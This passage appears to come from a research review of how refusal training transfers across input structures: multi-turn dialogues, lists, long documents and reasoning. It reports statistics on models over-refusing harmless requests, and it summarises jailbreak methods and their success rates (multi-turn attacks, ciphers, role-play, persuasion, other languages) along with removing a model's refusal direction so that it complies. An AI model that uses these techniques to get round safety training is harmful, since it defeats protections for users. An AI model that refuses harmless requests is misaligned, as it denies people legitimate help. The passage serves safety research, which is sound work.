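After supervised training, the transfer ratio was 0.32, so single-turn examples produced about a third of the gain that multi-turn dialogues did. After reinforcement learning, the ratio fell to 0.11 because multi-turn training produced a larger gain than before and single-turn training produced a smaller one.

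The largest loss was on MMSafe, where single-turn reinforcement learning cut the safety score from 18.3 to 6.3, just above the untrained model's score. The helpfulness score on the same dialogues fell from 41.0 to 19.2, so the model may have become worse at conversation in general rather than specifically less willing to refuse. Reinforcement learning on single prompts rewards responses that score well on those prompts and does not correct poor behaviour at later turns.

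Two features of the design probably favour the multi-turn data. A six-turn dialogue contains six replies to learn from, so the multi-turn model had more training unless the single-turn set was correspondingly larger. The training and test dialogues also came from the same process, in which a language model expanded single prompts into conversations, so the multi-turn model may partly have learned patterns specific to that process.

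A test on SafeMT, which other researchers built, reduces the second concern. The full multi-turn training lowered the attack success rate from 25.6% to 6.2% on two-turn dialogues, and from 33.5% to 20.8% on eight-turn ones. The drop was smaller at eight turns even though nearly half of the supervised dialogues and three-quarters of the reinforcement learning dialogues had at least seven turns. Safety training on long dialogues evidently didn't make the model as safe in them as in short ones.

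The way the model learned from the dialogues mattered too. The supervised stage used 12,934 dialogues in which every reply met a safety threshold. In the second stage, which used another 2,000, a tutor model played the user, adapted its next message to the reply it had just received, and scored each reply. The reward for a whole dialogue was

R = λ × (lowest reply score) + (1 − λ) × (average reply score)

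with each score scaled from 0 to 1. If nine replies score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, but with λ = 0.5 the reward is only 0.45. Good replies therefore can't hide a single bad one.

Removing either this reward or the adaptive messages lowered the average safety score from 55.6 to 51.1. Skipping the supervised stage lowered it much further, to 24.5, close to the result of supervised training on single turns. Adding conversations only during reinforcement learning was not enough, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the safe replies that a model already produces.

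### From conversations to single messages

Transfer from multi-turn training to single prompts was stronger than the reverse. After multi-turn supervised training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 79.9 on single prompts, higher than with any of the single-turn methods. With SPA-VL as the single-turn comparison, the transfer ratio is about 1.25, although the two methods used different data. The full multi-turn training also gave the larger model its best single-prompt score, 87.9, compared with 82.5 for TIS.

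Multi-turn data include some single-turn inputs, because every dialogue begins with a single message, but single-turn data contain no later turns. This explains part of the asymmetry, but not all of it. Most of the training dialogues opened with a harmless message, and only 4% of the supervised dialogues had one or two turns, so the model had little direct training in refusing a harmful opening message.

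*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in text-only models. Its training method, MUSE-D, uses conversations in which a second model, playing the user, tried many ways to get a harmful reply from Llama 3 8B. Where this succeeded, the method treats the harmful reply as the rejected answer and a safer rewrite as the preferred one. It also trains on earlier turns from which many of the attempted continuations ended in harmful replies, even if the reply at that turn was not itself harmful.

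These earlier turns helped on ActorAttack, a multi-turn test, where Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful replies to 57.0% of requests before training, 38.5% after standard preference training and 14.5% after MUSE-D. The researchers also ran four single-turn tests, although the training contained no single-turn attacks. The table shows the attack success rates on these tests before and after MUSE-D.

| Type of single-turn test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
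|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded requests | 9.5% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 2.0% |
| Ciphers | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 68.5% → 43.0% |
| Requests written as code | 27.5% → 26.0% | 59.0% → 48.5% | 35.5% → 31.5% |
| Other languages | 80.0% → 42.5% | 63.5% → 41.0% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

Refusals transferred almost completely to reworded requests in ordinary language, which probably resemble messages in the training conversations. They transferred much less to requests written as code, and on Qwen they did not transfer to other languages at all. Learning to refuse in conversations may therefore remove the difference in structure but still leave the model worse at handling unfamiliar wording or encodings.

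Some of the improvement may also come from the model refusing more requests in general. Yan and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and conversation quality, none of which measures over-refusal directly. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues later trained Llama 3.1 8B with MUSE, the model's over-refusal rate on XSTest roughly tripled.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal after training on SafeMTData, a public set of 1,680 safe dialogues. They fine-tuned three models on it and tested them on four sets of harmless prompts. The table shows the over-refusal rates on two of those sets.

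| Model | XSTest before | XSTest after | PHTest before | PHTest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0% | 46.0% | 5.6% | 53.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 53.6% | 13.0% | 58.7% |

These large increases weaken the evidence for transfer from conversations to single messages, because a generally more cautious model also refuses more harmful single messages. *SaFeR-Steer* included harmless dialogues in its training data. But it measured helpfulness on safety benchmarks, where the judge could give a correct refusal full marks, so those scores can't rule out a general increase in caution.

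The amount of over-refusal depends heavily on the training method. Preference training on dialogues from the same source left Llama 3 8B with an over-refusal rate of 20.0% on XSTest. Lu and colleagues propose a method that trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful material apart from those of sensitive but harmless questions. With this method, the over-refusal rate was 8.4%, close to the original 6.8%. The attack success rate on ActorAttack was 16.5%, compared with 19.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.5% before any fine-tuning. On PHTest, however, the model trained with this method still refused 28.7% of harmless prompts, about twice the original rate.

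### Which conversations the data contain

SafeMTData covers few ways of leading a conversation towards harm, because all its conversations come from a single method, ActorAttack. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more varied set called XGuard-Train. Its conversations, about 30,000 in total, are based on 10,000 direct harmful requests from WildJailbreak in 13 risk categories. The researchers used their own method, also called X-Teaming, to plan conversations with different personas, settings and approaches. They then replaced the tested model's harmful replies with refusals.

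Conversations average 5.08 turns in SafeMTData and 5.10 in XGuard-Train. The two sets differ more in how varied their strategies are. On a measure of dissimilarity between plans for the same request, X-Teaming scored 0.70 and ActorAttack 0.28. Comparing the sets therefore helps show whether safety data only needs to include conversations of the right length.

Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on general instructions, with or without one of these datasets. They used 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen on both tests and for Llama on ActorAttack.

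| Training data | Qwen, ActorAttack | Qwen, X-Teaming | Llama, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 21.4% | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| With SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% | 8.9% |
| With XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% | 18.9% |

Each dataset protected best against the method that had generated it. SafeMTData hardly helped Qwen against X-Teaming, although its training conversations were about as long as X-Teaming's. XGuard-Train also protected Llama against ActorAttack, more than halving the attack success rate, but it helped Qwen much less. XGuard-Train is also larger, so its better average result could come from having more examples as well as from greater variety.

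The X-Teaming results for Llama are less clear because the figures in the study's text and table differ. In the text, the attack success rate is 49.1% with SafeMTData and 22.6% with XGuard-Train, while in the table the rates are 93.7% and 52.2%. XGuard-Train does better in both, but the table's figures come from a stronger form of the test with up to 50 plans per request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 40% of the time with ten attempts and 92% of the time with fifty.

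In experiments by Lu and colleagues, SafeMTData transferred better to other strategies. Ordinary fine-tuning on it lowered Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on two tests that were not used to generate the data, from 25.0% to 0.5% on RedQueen and from 34.0% to 8.0% on Crescendo. Yet Rahman and colleagues found that X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8% of requests against a version of the same model trained on SafeMTData, compared with 85.5% against the original. X-Teaming is a harder test because it revises its plans after refusals and makes many attempts, but persistence alone doesn't explain why the training brought no improvement. The model had probably learned to refuse based on some feature of its training conversations that X-Teaming's conversations lacked.

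Training on conversations doesn't always help with single messages either. After training on XGuard-Train, Llama gave harmful replies to 7.5% of direct requests in the WildGuard benchmark, up from 6.7%, and to 23.7% of disguised ones, down from 25.8%. Qwen became slightly worse on both, going from 10.0% to 13.1% on direct requests and from 27.3% to 28.8% on disguised ones. The rates for direct requests were already fairly low, which left less room for improvement, but the rates for disguised requests were not. The stronger transfer from conversations to single messages therefore depends on the training recipe.

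### Changing the training method but not the data

All of these comparisons change the training examples. *TRACE*, from October 2026, instead kept a fixed set of 400 single-turn examples and changed how the model learned from them. Each example has a harmful request, a safe reply and a rejected reply. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of the safe reply equally, although some tokens have much more to do with refusing than others.

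To find those tokens, the method compares two fixed copies of the original model. One is unchanged, and the other has had its tendency to refuse removed. For each token of the safe reply, the method computes

rⱼ = log p(token j | unchanged copy) − log p(token j | copy without refusal)

The value is high for words that only the refusing model would be likely to write. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" may have a high value, while "I" has a lower one because many helpful answers also begin that way. But once the model has written "I", it is easier for it to continue with a refusal. The method therefore gives each token credit for what follows:

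Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

The main experiments used λ = 0.5, so credit halves with every step back. In a simplified reply of two tokens, if "I" has a value of 1.0 and "cannot" a value of 1.5, their totals are 1.75 (1.0 + 0.5 × 1.5) and 1.5, so the opening word counts for more than the word that states the refusal. The method then converts the totals into training weights, which it limits so that no single token dominates.

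A second part of the method selects up to ten tokens in the rejected reply whose probability has risen most compared with the original model, and trains against each of them together with likely alternatives. Without the alternatives, the model might avoid one harmful wording and use another. A third part limits how far training changes the model, which helps preserve its other abilities.

The researchers applied this method and seven earlier ones to five models, using the same 400 examples. They then ran seven multi-turn tests, in which an attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful reply at any turn. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tests.

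| Model | Original model | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

(The figures published for the original Qwen 3.5 27B are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B on all seven tests, which is probably a copying error.)

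The new method averaged 28.98% across the five models. The study compares this with 52.81% for earlier work, but that figure is the average for one earlier method, W-DOOR. Choosing the best earlier method for each model gives 51.88%, so the comparison hardly changes. The new method had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and test.

This result makes it harder to attribute multi-turn failures only to a lack of conversations in the safety data. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the 400 examples left the average attack success rate at about 60%, while the new method lowered it to 27.1% without adding any conversations. The token weighting accounts for much of the difference. Removing it raised the new method's rate to 50.4%, and adding it to standard preference training lowered that method's rate from 58.9% to 41.3%. Weighting tokens only by their own values, with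 no credit for later ones, gave a rate of 43.6%.

The reason single-turn training should help in conversations is less certain. Refusals begin with much the same words whatever came before, so making those words more likely after single messages may also make them more likely after several turns. *TRACE* also derives conditions under which single-turn training limits the risk in a conversation, but the experiment doesn't establish that its models meet them.

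Refusal training on one input structure can make a model less safe on another. All seven earlier methods raised Qwen 3.6 27B's attack success rate in conversations from 47.1% to between 54.7% and 59.4%. The model's developer may already have trained it on varied conversations, and fine-tuning on 400 short examples may have weakened what it had learned. *SaFeR-Steer* reports a similar effect from single-turn reinforcement learning.

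Greater caution explains some of the improvement from the new method, but probably not most of it. Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a weaker limit on how far training could change the model, the over-refusal rate was 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, but the average attack success rate was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR. This comparison is fair, but it covers only one model and single prompts. In one published conversation, the trained model listed common criticisms of political leaders, then refused to say which were most often made of the current president. A test with harmless conversations would measure how common such refusals are.

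Other details of the experiment favour the new method. The researchers chose its settings on Llama 3.1 8B using the same tests they report, so the result for that model is probably somewhat optimistic. For the two 27-billion-parameter models, they ran W-DOOR without its token weights. The comparisons on Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3.5 9B avoid both problems and show an improvement at least as large as on the bigger models.

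Many attacks still succeeded against the new method. The attack success rate averaged about 17% on the two tests that replay fixed user messages and about 34% on the five in which another model adapts its messages to the replies. X-Teaming was the hardest test, with an average rate of 54.0% and a rate of 76.7% on Qwen 3.5 9B.

X-Teaming typically used 70 turns on each request in these tests, so even rare failures add up. If a model has an independent chance p of giving a harmful reply at each turn, the chance of at least one in T turns is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 1%, this is about 5% over 5 turns but 51% over 70. Keeping it to 5% over 70 turns requires p to be about 0.07%. Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model can refuse at nearly every turn and still fail most long tests.

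A high failure rate on X-Teaming is therefore compatible with substantial transfer from single messages. It could also mean that refusals still weaken in particular kinds of conversation that the 400 examples don't represent. Publishing the failure rate at each turn would help distinguish these explanations, because a steady rate would suggest that failures accumulate over turns, while a rising rate would suggest that the conversation itself weakens refusal. *TRACE* compares training methods on single-turn data only, so it is still unknown how much adding conversations to the data would reduce the remaining failures. Applying the same token weighting to multi-turn examples would help answer this.

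## Training experiments with formats, length, harmless examples and reasoning

Refusals carry over only partly to conversations, unsurprisingly, since a conversation changes a prompt a great deal. Much smaller changes can also affect refusals. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained to refuse harmful questions with models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

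The researchers took 2,000 harmful questions from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a safe reply to each, usually a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo also turned the questions into instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". They added up to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model with no refusal training, on the mix. Almost all of the model's refusals therefore came from data the researchers had chosen, unlike in most experiments on conversations.

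One version of the model was trained on safety examples written as questions, another on examples written as instructions, and a third on an equal mix of the two. The question-trained version had a low average harmfulness score, so much of its safety training generalized. But it complied with harmful instructions more often than the instruction-trained version did. The mixed version was also safer than the question-trained one, although only half of its safety examples were instructions.

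This experiment tests wording rather than input structure, because a question and an instruction are both a single request in a single message. It also doesn't fully hold content fixed. One of the sample conversions the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo turned a question about how to kill people into a request for a poem on the subject. Instructions may also be a harder test regardless of training, because even a model trained without safety data answered opinion questions more safely than instructions on the same topics. Bianchi and colleagues caution that their test prompts vary little in phrasing. The models are now of historical interest, but the experiment is still a simple example of how the coverage of training data can matter.

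It also showed that 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make replies much less harmful. Training on too many led the models to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones.

### Harmless examples in the same format

A model can over-refuse because of a prompt's format as well as its words. After their multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful questions in the format that requires the model to choose an answer and explain it. When they trained it only on harmful examples, it also began to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions.

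They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with answers, all in the same format. The attack success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts had a similar effect on over-refusal, but here the researchers matched the task format rather than the style of disguise.

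The experiment is a small pilot. With no failures in 60 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the gain in accuracy comes from only four questions. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the harmful-only version refused harmless questions.

The results are evidence that adding a missing format to the safety data can fix failures in that format, but the test used the same format as the training, so it didn't measure structural transfer. The model may also have learned to decide whether to refuse by looking at the options alone, if harmful questions in training always came with harmful options and harmless questions with harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested other models on harmful questions with harmless options, and the same test on the fine-tuned model would help check whether it relies on the options.

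### How closely the harmless examples must match

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied why refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests. Their term "refusal trigger" means a harmless part of a harmful training prompt that the model learns to associate with refusing. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains two harmless parts, the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video.

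To find these triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep as much of the rest as possible. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%. It refused 45.4% of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to be much less like the training prompts, so over-refusal was more common on requests that closely resembled the harmful data.

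The researchers then trained both models on these harmless requests, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, the public dataset that Bianchi and colleagues had also used. The table averages their results over three sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. Both models were "uncensored" versions that seldom refused before this training.

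| Model and training | Harmful replies, generic data | Harmful replies, matched data | Over-refusal, generic data | Over-refusal, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | 0.5% | 4.4% | 89.6% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, supervised | 0.3% | 3.2% | 67.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 13.3% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than a generic set almost ninety times as large. They also led to more harmful replies, especially with reinforcement learning. Some of that increase may not be real, because the scoring counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

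The model's refusals depended on how closely the harmless training examples matched the harmful ones. With the original matched data, the supervised Llama 3 model refused 21.1% of one set of ordinary requests. With rewritten versions that could drop a single detail, it refused 54.6%, almost as many as the 57.2% with generic data. The same change lowered the attack success rate on a set of harmful prompts from 8.0% to 3.5%. Closely matched harmless examples evidently make the model distinguish more finely between harmful and harmless requests, but also make it comply with a few more harmful ones.

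Generic harmless data don't always work this badly. The supervised Llama 3 model with generic data refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, an extreme result given that it had just trained on thousands of helpful answers. Bianchi and colleagues combined refusals with the same kind of data and saw no loss on general benchmarks. The starting models and the balance of the training differed, so Xue and colleagues' comparison may overstate the general advantage of matched data.

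Their harmless examples match the harmful ones in subject and wording, whereas those of Chen and colleagues match in format. Both kinds of match are probably useful for training a model to refuse harmful requests in lists. The training data would then include harmless lists, some of them on subjects close to the harmful ones. Neither study varies the two kinds of match separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

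### Long documents in the safety data

Adding examples of a missing input structure to the training data takes more resources when the inputs are long. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents 17,000 safety examples that average 40,900 tokens. (Lu and colleagues have a separate benchmark of the same name.) Each example has a long text, a question and a safe reply. Some pair a harmless text with a harmful question, while in others part or all of the text is harmful.

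The most useful comparison is between training data with the long texts and the same questions and replies without them. The researchers fine-tuned two models on each version, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary long-document training data. They did the same with HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two public sets of short safety data. The table shows how often the models chose the safe reply on the study's own long-context test.

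| Safety data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety without the long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and ordinary long-document data can't replace long safety data, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The short safety data produced 0.64 of the full gain on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen, by the transfer ratio used for conversations. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the right questions and replies, and the long texts added about four or five points. The short data may also be an unfairly weak comparison, because some of its questions probably make little sense without the text they refer to.

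For each case in the test, the model picks one of four replies. Typically, one misunderstands the task, one fails to find the relevant information, one recognizes the risk but is still unsafe, and one is safe. Like the choices in *SG-Bench*, this measures whether a model recognizes a safe reply, not whether it would refuse or write a safe reply itself.

The study also tested transfer to new tasks and greater lengths, using six models trained on LongSafety without the ordinary long-document data. The share of safe choices rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points on tasks that resembled the training data and by 11.9 points on tasks absent from it. If the models had mainly learned the tasks they practised, one would expect the larger gain on the familiar tasks. They may have learned a general preference for cautious replies that happened to help more on the new tasks, but the study doesn't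 explain the pattern.

Weak evidence suggests that the gains from training carry over to longer texts. The researchers trained the models on examples of at most 32,000 tokens and tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its full gain of about 15 points at both limits. Llama 3.1 8B's gain shrank from 7.4 points at 32,000 tokens to 1.4 at 128,000, while the other four models kept most or all of theirs. However, the test texts average only 41,900 tokens, so raising the limit to 128,000 probably made few of them much longer. Scores at the two higher limits were nearly identical, which fits this explanation.

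Transfer from long prompts to short ones was stronger than the reverse, just as transfer from conversations to single messages was. On SALAD-Bench, a test with short but disguised harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score rose from 5.9 to 13.8 after training on the short version of the data and to 33.7 after training on the long version. Qwen's scores followed the same pattern. The study has no direct test of over-refusal, but both models also improved on ordinary tasks with long documents, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse all long prompts.

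### Reasoning as an alternative to coverage

Safety data can't contain every input structure that users or software might produce. Developers might need to cover fewer of them if a model worked out what a prompt asks for before deciding whether to help. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea. As in Reflection's later method, a model first writes its reasoning with a safety policy in the prompt. The policy is then removed from the prompts for training, so the model has to learn both the policy and how to apply it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has access to the policy.

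OpenAI argues that ordinary safety training forces a model to infer the rules from labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and draws the boundary between harmful and harmless requests poorly. The possible benefit for structural transfer is easier to see by splitting the reply in two. If c is the reasoning and y is the final reply to a prompt x, then

log p(c, y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | x, c)

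If c states plainly that the user wants something harmful, the second term, which covers the step from reasoning to refusal, can be much the same whether x is a single question, a list or a long document. The reasoning then serves the same purpose as Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail, which rewrote prompts into plain English. But the first term still depends on how x is arranged, because a model that doesn't notice the harmful item in a long list can't reason about it.

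OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but its announcement gives no figures. In the published example, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, decodes a request written in a simple letter-substitution code, compares it with the policy and refuses. The code changes the request's wording or encoding, not its structure. The announcement also compares o1 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which differ from it in much more than their safety training.

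More recent work from the company, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), found that training on realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour outside the subject areas it had trained on. Subject areas differ in content, so this doesn't settle whether the improvement extends to the same request structured in a new way.

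### Training on reasons and training on refusals

Wang, Qin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, neither of which had earlier safety training, on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. In one version, the replies to harmful requests were plain refusals. In the other, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasoning before each refusal, following guidelines that the researchers then removed from the prompts. Under these guidelines, GPT-4o had to reflect on its reasoning, score how safe each stage was, and base the final reply on that score.

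The table shows attack success rates for the smaller model. In the columns for 8 and 64 samples, the researchers drew that many replies to each prompt, and in effect an attack counted as successful only if none of the replies was safe.

| Test | Refusal training | With 8 samples | With 64 samples | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
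| Cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Changed tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Both versions refused almost all direct requests, which resembled the training data. On the other four tests, the reasoning version's first replies were far safer. The pattern was the same in the larger model, where reasoning training lowered the rate of unsafe replies from 94.5% to zero on ciphers and from 72.0% to 38.0% on persuasion.

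Training on more refusals of the same kind didn't reliably help. When Wang and colleagues increased the data from 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests to the full set, the smaller refusal-trained model's attack success rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on role-play and from 84.0% to 92.0% on persuasion. The reasoning-trained model's rate fell from 72.0% to 44.0% on persuasion and fell slightly on the other tests. The full set had six ordinary requests for every harmful one, compared with about three in the smaller set, which could account for some of the refusal-trained model's increase.

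The content of the reasoning also mattered. In a test with the smaller dataset, training on step-by-step reasoning alone only reduced the success rate of role-play attacks from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered it to 11.0%, and requiring the final reply to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, a model sometimes gave its own reasoning the worst safety score and then provided the harmful answer. A model can therefore identify a harmful request in its reasoning and still not refuse, so the second term in the formula above also needs training.

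Reasoning wasn't the most effective method on every test. When the researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, persuasion attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time with their method, compared with 32.0% for the original model. Two methods that directly train a model's internal representations had rates of 2.0% and 4.0%. The study measures coding, mathematics and tool use but not over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests in general. Its attack tests all involve wording, encoding or role-play, and none places a request in a list or after a set of documents.

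### Refusals that appear on a second attempt

The columns for repeated sampling suggest that the refusal-trained model may already have known enough about safety. Wang and colleagues conclude that it did, but that it used this knowledge inconsistently. If so, a training method that draws out existing knowledge could partly replace wider coverage.

But a low rate with 64 samples is weak evidence for this, because even a small chance of a safe reply adds up over many samples. If a model complied 95% of the time, independently for each sample, it would still give at least one safe reply in 34% of cases with 8 samples and in 96% with 64, so it would look almost perfectly safe with 64 samples.

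The table gives a rough idea of this chance for the prompts on which the refusal-trained model failed at first. If all of those prompts had the same chance of a safe reply, the results with eight samples would imply a chance of about 10% for role-play, 7% for ciphers, 5% for changed tense and 4% for persuasion. Prompts vary, so the average chance is probably higher, but on many prompts the model must have complied nearly every time. Some of the safe replies may have been confused or off-topic, since random sampling produces more of those. Sampling harmless requests the same number of times would show how many refusals arise by chance.

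Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning from seven other models, some larger and some smaller than the models being trained. They used a stricter measure, sampling eight replies to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts on which a model failed in a single attempt, more than half of its eight replies were safe. Those failures look more like inconsistency than missing knowledge. They also show that training on reasoning had not made refusal dependable, even in models that had learned to write plausible safety reasoning.

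Picking out the safe reply is harder without a judge. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the reply in which the model was most confident, the attack success rate rose by between 46% and 87% across three tests. Choosing the reply whose internal representation least resembled the one the original model produced before safety training lowered the rate by between 28% and 35%, but scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by 7.6% and 11.4%. This second method still lowered the attack success rate after further reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the inconsistency either.

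### Reasoning about unfamiliar structures

The most relevant evidence on structure comes from tests that vary how much a model reasons about the same prompts, and the results are mixed. More reasoning effort made gpt-oss-20b much safer when it had to infer a harmful aim from a long text. In the multiple-choice tests by Chen and colleagues, reasoning helped Qwen3 8B very little. When the researchers turned reasoning on, its highest attack success rate in any format fell from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese but rose from 98.3% to 99.7% in English.

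Differences between the two tasks could explain this. In the long texts, gpt-oss-20b often failed to recognize the harmful aim, and reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice it. In the multiple-choice prompts, the harm is usually obvious, but the prompt format requires a choice and has no option to decline, so more reasoning may only help the model compare the options. The models also differ, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b specifically to reason about its safety policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning alone may not restore refusal, and that models also need practice at refusing in structured tasks.

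A direct test would train one model on reasoning about single requests and another on plain refusals across a range of input structures, then evaluate both on lists, documents and conversations. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* comes closest, but it doesn't compare its two safety-trained models with one trained on a wider range of structures. We can't yet say how many structured examples a given amount of safety reasoning could replace.

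### Refusing after a reply has begun

The coverage of training data matters for replies as well as prompts. In ordinary safety data, refusals begin within the first few words, so a model gets little training in refusing later in a reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) counted where refusals occurred in Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to 800 harmful prompts of various kinds. The refusal began within the first five tokens in 478 replies and later in only two.

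Their training method places part of a harmful reply before the refusal. If y is the safe reply and z is a harmful reply to the same prompt x, training minimizes

−log p(y | x, z₁ … zₖ) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

The first term teaches the model to refuse after a random number of harmful tokens. The second teaches it to begin an apology at every position in the harmful reply. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens. On Llama 3 70B, the average attack success rate over several tests was 8.8%, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety training on the same base model. The average score for mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness hardly changed. The study did not separately test over-refusal.

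Although lists seem a natural use for this method, late refusals can't be the main difficulty with them. A model that answers six harmless questions in order does have to refuse the seventh partway through its reply. But when Kim and colleagues moved the harmful question from first to last, harmful replies became less common. If the model could refuse only at the start of a reply, they should have become more common.

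## Measurements inside the model

Researchers measure what happens inside a model before and during its reply to find out why it answers a harmful request in an unfamiliar structure. The model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which happened, and the two failures need different training. In the first case, safety data need to teach the model to recognize harm in that structure, while in the second, training needs to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal.

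### Representations, probes and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's representation (or activation). In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. These models read from left to right, so a token's representation depends only on the token itself and the text before it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on representations. To build a linear probe for harm, they collect representations h of harmful and harmless prompts, then fit weights w and a threshold b so that w·h is above b for the harmful prompts and below it for the harmless ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A successful probe shows that the representations contain information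 that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but not that the model uses it.

Changing a representation and watching the reply gives stronger evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, did this with a method from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. They subtract the average representation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones:

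r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Scaling r to length 1 gives r̂, the refusal direction. To remove it, they subtract the part of each representation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

In two dimensions, removing the refusal direction r̂ = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4). Removing this direction at every layer makes a model answer most of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse more. *TRACE* used a model with its refusal direction removed to find the tokens that matter most in a refusal.

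Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and declining to answer unclear questions. The directions differed, but adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

### Registering harm without refusing

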